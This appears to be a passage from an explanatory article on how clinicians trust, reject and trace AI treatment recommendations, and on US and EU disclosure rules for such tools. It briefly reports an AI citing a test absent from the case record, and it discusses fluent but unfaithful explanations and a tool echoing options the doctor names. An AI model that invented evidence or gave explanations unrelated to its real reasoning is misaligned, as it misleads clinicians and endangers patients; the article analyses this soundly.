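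Over-reliance persists even among physicians trained to use AI. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes an experiment by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Lahore, Pakistan. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Those who could consult accurate AI advice throughout averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained errors in three of the six cases.

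In one of these cases, the AI suggested the wrong nerve disease and cited an electromyogram (a test of muscle activity) that was not in the case materials. A physician could have caught the error by comparing the explanation with the record, which is simpler than judging whether the reasoning was sound. Because everyone took the course, the experiment can't show how much worse the physicians would have done without it.

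Bihorac also describes a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues of 457 American clinicians who diagnosed patients with acute breathing failure. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to restore their accuracy. A clinician who sees this still has to work out whether those parts were a good reason for the model's answer.

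Doctors can continue to follow poor advice even after they see the results. The Russian article *Doctors continued to trust mistaken AI prompts despite data on recovery* (Khusainov, 2026) reports two online experiments by Vinas, Blanco and Matute with 223 doctors in total. The doctors imagined treating a rare disease with a new, unproven drug. Before each decision, an AI system classified the patient as more or less likely to respond, and afterwards the doctors learned whether the patient had recovered. They often followed the wrong classifications even though the outcomes contradicted them. In one of the experiments, they failed to recognise that the drug didn't work.

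These experiments suggest that experience alone may not correct a poor recommendation, though they didn't test explanations. A doctor prescribing a new drug also has no habits or earlier cases to compare the advice with.

Doctors can also reject good advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), a study of an abnormal lining of the gullet that can become cancerous, found that doctors disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. Experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust the AI. The expertise that could help them recognise bad advice could also lead them to dismiss correct indications.

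In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy Across Clinician Experience*, clinicians and an AI tool disagreed 499 times about images of the ear. Clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these cases, and it was correct in 379 of them (95.9%). When they rejected it, their final diagnosis was correct in only 33 of 104 cases (31.7%). Professors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 65.8% of disagreements, compared with 84.0% for senior residents.

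Clinicians would have done better to follow this tool more often, but the physicians in the sepsis experiment would have done badly by always following theirs. A general instruction to trust AI more, or less, would therefore have helped in one study and hurt in the other. Physicians can sometimes judge for themselves which suggestions to follow, as those who filtered the AI's suggestions in the study by Bergamaschi and colleagues did.

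### Why more trust need not mean better decisions

Studies of explanations measure outcomes such as how much clinicians trust the tool, how often they agree with it, how good their decisions are, and what happens to patients. An explanation can increase trust and agreement without improving decisions.

Suppose a clinician and a tool disagree on 100 patients, and exactly one of them is right each time. Let *r* be the share of cases in which the tool is right. The clinician switches to the tool's choice at rate *s* when it is right and rate *w* when it is wrong. Then

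share of correct decisions = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *w*)

In this invented example, a clinician who sees no explanation switches to the tool's recommendation in 60% of cases where the tool is right and 20% of cases where it is wrong. A persuasive explanation raises both rates by 20 percentage points.

| Tool is right in | Agreement, without → with explanation | Correct decisions, without → with explanation |
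|---|---|---|
| 30 cases | 32 → 52 | 74 → 66 |
| 50 cases | 40 → 60 | 70 → 70 |
| 70 cases | 48 → 68 | 66 → 74 |

Agreement rises by 20 cases in every row, but decisions improve only when the tool is right in more than half of the disagreements. The tool's overall accuracy doesn't show which row applies, because it also includes the many patients on whom the clinician and the tool agree. A tool that is right for 90% of patients could still be wrong in most of the cases where a specialist disagrees with it.

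A more useful explanation would help the clinician tell good advice from bad. If it raised *s* from 60% to 70% and lowered *w* from 20% to 10%, correct decisions would rise from 70 to 80 in the middle row. Agreement would stay at 40, so a study that measured only agreement would show no effect.

An explanation helps a clinician judge a recommendation only if it reveals something that is more likely to be true when the advice is wrong, such as a missing fact, an outdated source or a rule meant for another kind of patient. If it lists healthy nerves as an assumption, the watchmaker's oncologist can immediately see that the assumption is false. A fluent paragraph about the benefits of two drugs would sound equally convincing whether or not the tool had accounted for his numb feet. This is one reason a plausible but unfaithful explanation can be harmful. Conflicting explanations of the same output,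 which some intensive care staff didn't mind, can also leave a clinician more confident but no better at spotting errors.

Some studies measure trust and agreement without measuring whether decisions improved. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study of internal medicine faculty, published in October. The physicians rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as specialists' advice and adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate, whichever source they believed it came from. This suggests that an AI label did not make them dismiss a recommendation. Equal adoption is desirable if the two kinds of advice are equally good, but the study's adoption rates can't establish whether they are.

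A better design sets the correct answers in advance and measures trust and behaviour separately. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, uses this design. Participants accept or reject each of 21 recommendations and rate their trust in it, so the researchers can check whether trust is higher when the advice is correct.

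Clinicians may also agree with a tool for reasons unrelated to its advice or explanation. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If doctors come to fear this, they could agree with the tool more often, even when they think it is wrong.

None of the experiments on clinicians' decisions described here measured what happened to real patients. Even the sepsis study, which measured the quality of decisions, relied on written cases and a panel's ratings. A trial could randomly assign clinicians to see treatment advice with or without an explanation and then follow their patients, but it might have to be very large. Suppose patients have a 20% risk of death, and an explanation leads to a better treatment for 1 in 10 of them, which lowers their risk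 to 15%. The overall death rate would fall only from 20% to 19.5%. A trial would need about 100,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more still because patients of the same clinician tend to receive similar care.

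## What must a tool disclose, and how can a clinic trace one disagreement?

American and European rules can require a developer to disclose a tool's sources, training data and general logic. None of the rules described here requires a test of whether the reasons shown with a recommendation are the ones that produced it, so a clinic that wants to know has to run its own tests.

### The American exemption for reviewable software

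The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, which can include software that supports treatment decisions. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings or genetic sequences. It must work with medical information, such as patient records and guidelines. It must support a health professional's decisions rather than a patient's. Its developer must also intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis for such recommendations" and not rely primarily on them.

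*Clinical Decision Support Software*, the guidance that FDA (2026) issued on 29 January, explains how a developer can meet this last condition. The developer should use plain language to describe the intended patients, the information the tool needs, its general method, the data it is based on and the results of validation studies. The developer should also identify the tool's sources, for example by giving a guideline's date or version. The tool's output should point out missing or unexpected patient data. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may use other approaches.

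In one passage, FDA comes closer to recommending that a tool disclose the drivers of its answer. It notes that clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to a guideline's criteria. In an app that follows written rules, that match is how the app reached its answer. A language model can write an equally clear match that had no influence on its answer, and FDA's recommendations for this condition don't include checking whether the match had any influence.

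FDA also considers that software for urgent, critical decisions cannot meet the condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The sepsis system, which recommends fluids and vasopressors every four hours, would probably fail for this reason, while a tool for choosing the next myeloma treatment could pass.

A tool that offers only one treatment may also fall outside device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. This is awkward to apply in a disputed case, because the specialist may not agree that only one option is appropriate.

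### A disclosure rule that ends on 28 December

Other American rules cover electronic health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a voluntary certification scheme that hospitals rely on to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, developers of certified software that includes a predictive tool have had to give users 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include who built and paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and its known risks. ONC's *Decision Support Interventions* explains that the duty covers tools supplied as part of the certified product, so it doesn't apply to a separate website that a clinician opens in a browser.

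ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule published on 28 October, will end this duty. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that developers will no longer have to display source attributes for predictive tools or meet the programme's requirements for managing those tools' risks.

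ONC argued for the removal on the grounds that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee these tools, and Nonalgorithmic adds that many of the tools fall outside FDA's device review. A hospital can still demand the same information in its contract, and again with each model update.

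Even the full list of attributes describes a tool only in general. It could show that the training data ended in 2023, which would help explain why a tool omits a drug approved in 2026, but it couldn't show why the tool chose a particular treatment for a particular patient.

### The EU AI Act

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy, its limits and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The article sets no test of whether such an explanation is faithful.

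Under Article 86, a person can ask for an explanation of a decision if the organisation relied on a high-risk system's output to make it, it significantly affects them, and they believe it harms their health, safety or rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A hospital could truthfully answer that an AI tool suggested a drug and the oncologist agreed because of the cancer's stage, without anyone knowing why the tool suggested that drug.

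The right in Article 86 also covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes emergency triage but not treatment recommendations in general. A treatment tool is more likely to count as high-risk because it is a medical device, which would bring it under Article 13 but not Article 86.

Article 13 doesn't apply yet because amendments in force by late July 2026 postponed it, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Article 86 is in a later chapter, but without those rules in effect, it is doubtful that a patient could use it before December 2027.

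### Tracing one disagreement

The following procedure combines methods that researchers have used separately. Nobody has validated it as a whole, and the case and its numbers are invented.

A 69-year-old piano teacher in Ohio has multiple myeloma that has returned after two lines of therapy. Her family doctor asks an AI tool which treatment she should have next, and it recommends an older three-drug combination that includes a weekly infusion. Her myeloma specialist chooses a new tablet, which American regulators approved in August 2026 for patients who have had at least one earlier line of therapy. In tests, AI tools have left out new myeloma drugs, but the cause may differ from case to case.

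The clinic first asks the specialist to write down the reasons for the choice, before any test results can influence them. The specialist cites a trial in which the tablet controlled myeloma for longer in patients whose disease no longer responded to lenalidomide, a common myeloma drug. The specialist also notes that the teacher wants to avoid weekly trips to a hospital two hours away.

Next, the clinic saves the original question and answer and compares the question with the patient's record. The doctor had typed in the patient's age, earlier treatments and kidney function, but not that lenalidomide had stopped working or that the patient lives far from the hospital.

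The clinic then notes the date and region of each source. The tool cited a European guideline from 2025 and an American review from 2024, both older than the approval. Outdated sources are therefore a plausible cause of the disagreement, but not a proven one, because the tool may have retrieved newer documents without citing them.

Finally, the clinic submits six versions of the question, each 20 times in fresh sessions. The last five versions include the missing facts. For comparison, two of those five use an unsuitable drug that regulators have approved only after four earlier lines of treatment.

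| Version of the question | Drug counted | Answers recommending it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | New tablet | 0 of 20 |
| Missing facts added | New tablet | 0 of 20 |
| New tablet named as an option | New tablet | 9 of 20 |
| Unsuitable drug named as an option | Unsuitable drug | 7 of 20 |
| New tablet's approval document supplied | New tablet | 17 of 20 |
| Unsuitable drug's approval document supplied | Unsuitable drug | 2 of 20 |

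None of the 20 answers in the first row recommended the tablet, so the doctor probably didn't just happen to see an unusual answer. If the tool recommended the tablet in 14% of its answers, 20 in a row would leave it out only about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰).

When given the missing facts, the tool usually switched to an older treatment that needs no infusions. The facts therefore affected which older drug it chose, but their absence doesn't explain why it left out the new one.

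The tool may just be agreeing with whatever the doctor mentions. Naming the tablet seems to help, but naming the unsuitable drug had a similar effect. The difference between the two, 9 answers against 7, is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 15.

Supplying the approval documents gave the clearest result. The tool recommended the tablet in 17 answers when it had the tablet's document, but recommended the unsuitable drug in only 2 when it had that drug's document. It could apparently use the approval evidence and identify which patients it applied to. The tool most likely omitted the tablet because it had neither learned this evidence in training nor found it in a search. The developer could confirm this by checking which documents the tool retrieved for the original question. If the tablet's approval document was among them, the model failed to use it.

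Other results would have pointed to other causes.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The original question produces the tablet in 8 of 20 answers | The tool answers inconsistently |
| Adding the missing facts produces the tablet | The question was incomplete |
| Naming the tablet produces it in 18 answers, but naming the unsuitable drug produces that drug in only 2 | The tool had information about the tablet but didn't bring it up |
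| The sources are current but come from a country that hasn't approved the tablet | The tool used guidance for the wrong region |
| The tool still rejects the tablet with the approval document | It misread the document, or a patient fact counts against the tablet |
| The specialist considers both treatments equally effective and chose the tablet to spare her the travel | The specialist took account of a preference that the tool didn't know about |

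If the tool still rejects the tablet and blames her kidney function, for example, the clinic can run a counterfactual test on that value.

The trace shows why the tool left out the tablet, but not which treatment is better. If the trial excluded people with kidney function as poor as the teacher's, the specialist's choice would need review, even though the tool had omitted the tablet for a bad reason.

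A clinic could hardly submit 120 questions for every disagreement, but five runs of each version would usually be enough to detect an effect as large as the approval document's. The full procedure makes more sense when the same kind of disagreement keeps coming up.

### What doctors do when the AI disagrees

Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication, reports a survey of 204 American oncologists conducted between November 2022 and July 2023. The largest group (36.8%) said that if an AI system chose a different treatment from theirs, they would describe both treatments and let the patient choose. Most (84.8%) thought that oncologists should be able to explain such systems, but that patients didn't need an explanation. Andrew Hantel, one of the researchers, took the results as a sign that many physicians are unsure how to act when AI disagrees with them.

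The survey predates the rapid growth of today's tools, and it recorded what oncologists expected to do rather than what they did. Presenting both options is sensible when both are reasonable and the choice depends on the patient's priorities. But the piano teacher would be choosing between a new drug and a recommendation that was probably based on outdated sources, and she could easily mistake that recommendation for an independent expert opinion.

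Some doctors might follow the AI because they fear being sued. This differs from ordinary over-reliance because they suspect that the advice is worse. The malpractice research that Bettelheim reports gives them a motive. If the teacher did badly on the tablet, her lawyer could point out that the specialist had ignored the AI's recommendation, whereas the specialist could cite that recommendation as a defence if she did badly on the older drugs.

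A better explanation of the AI's advice wouldn't remove this motive, since the doctor already doubts the advice. A written reason for disagreeing might help the doctor's defence, but it would also prove the doctor knew about the recommendation. The experiments on clinicians' decisions described above didn't measure how often doctors defer for this reason.

### Learning from overrides

Clinicians override a recommendation when they reject or change it. Reviews of medication alerts have found override rates between 46% and 96%. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose using overrides to train the AI rather than treating them as failures. Their proposal came from work with a tool for managing chronic disease, and they have not yet published a validation of it.

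An override is an ambiguous signal because clinicians override for different reasons. Singh and colleagues distinguish five:

- The clinician knows something about the patient that the system doesn't.
- The clinician has the same information but judges it differently.
- The clinician agrees but lacks the time or staff to act.
- A local protocol requires something else.
- The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation.

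Only the second is direct evidence that the recommendation was wrong. Acceptance is ambiguous too, because a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations may not be evaluating them.

In one of their examples, 35 of 50 primary care clinicians override a correct recommendation to start a heart failure drug because they are unsure how to manage it. A system that counted every override equally would learn to stop recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias, and they try to prevent it by giving skilled clinicians more weight:

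weight = β₀ + β₁ × κ

Here κ is the clinician's estimated skill in that area, from 0 to 1, and β₀ and β₁ are constants that the developer chooses. The correction works only if the weights differ enough. Suppose the 35 have a skill of 0.2 and the other 15, who accept the drug, have a skill of 0.9. In a simplified version that only adds up the weights, β₀ = 0.1 and β₁ = 1 give the 35 overrides a total of 10.5 and the 15 acceptances a total of 15, so the system keeps the recommendation. With β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 0.5, the totals are 38.5 and 21.8, so the system drops the drug.

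Singh and colleagues acknowledge several other dangers. If skilled clinicians share a bad habit, the weighting reinforces it. Once a system stops making a recommendation, clinicians can no longer accept or override it, so the system may never receive feedback showing that the recommendation was right.

None of the five reasons quite fits a disagreement that arises because a specialist knows about a newly approved drug and the tool doesn't include it. The system also estimates a clinician's skill partly from how well its current model predicts their decisions. The piano teacher's specialist, who keeps choosing a tablet missing from the model, could therefore look unskilled and be given less weight. Singh and colleagues would check the trained system against patients' outcomes, but there are few outcomes for a newly approved drug.
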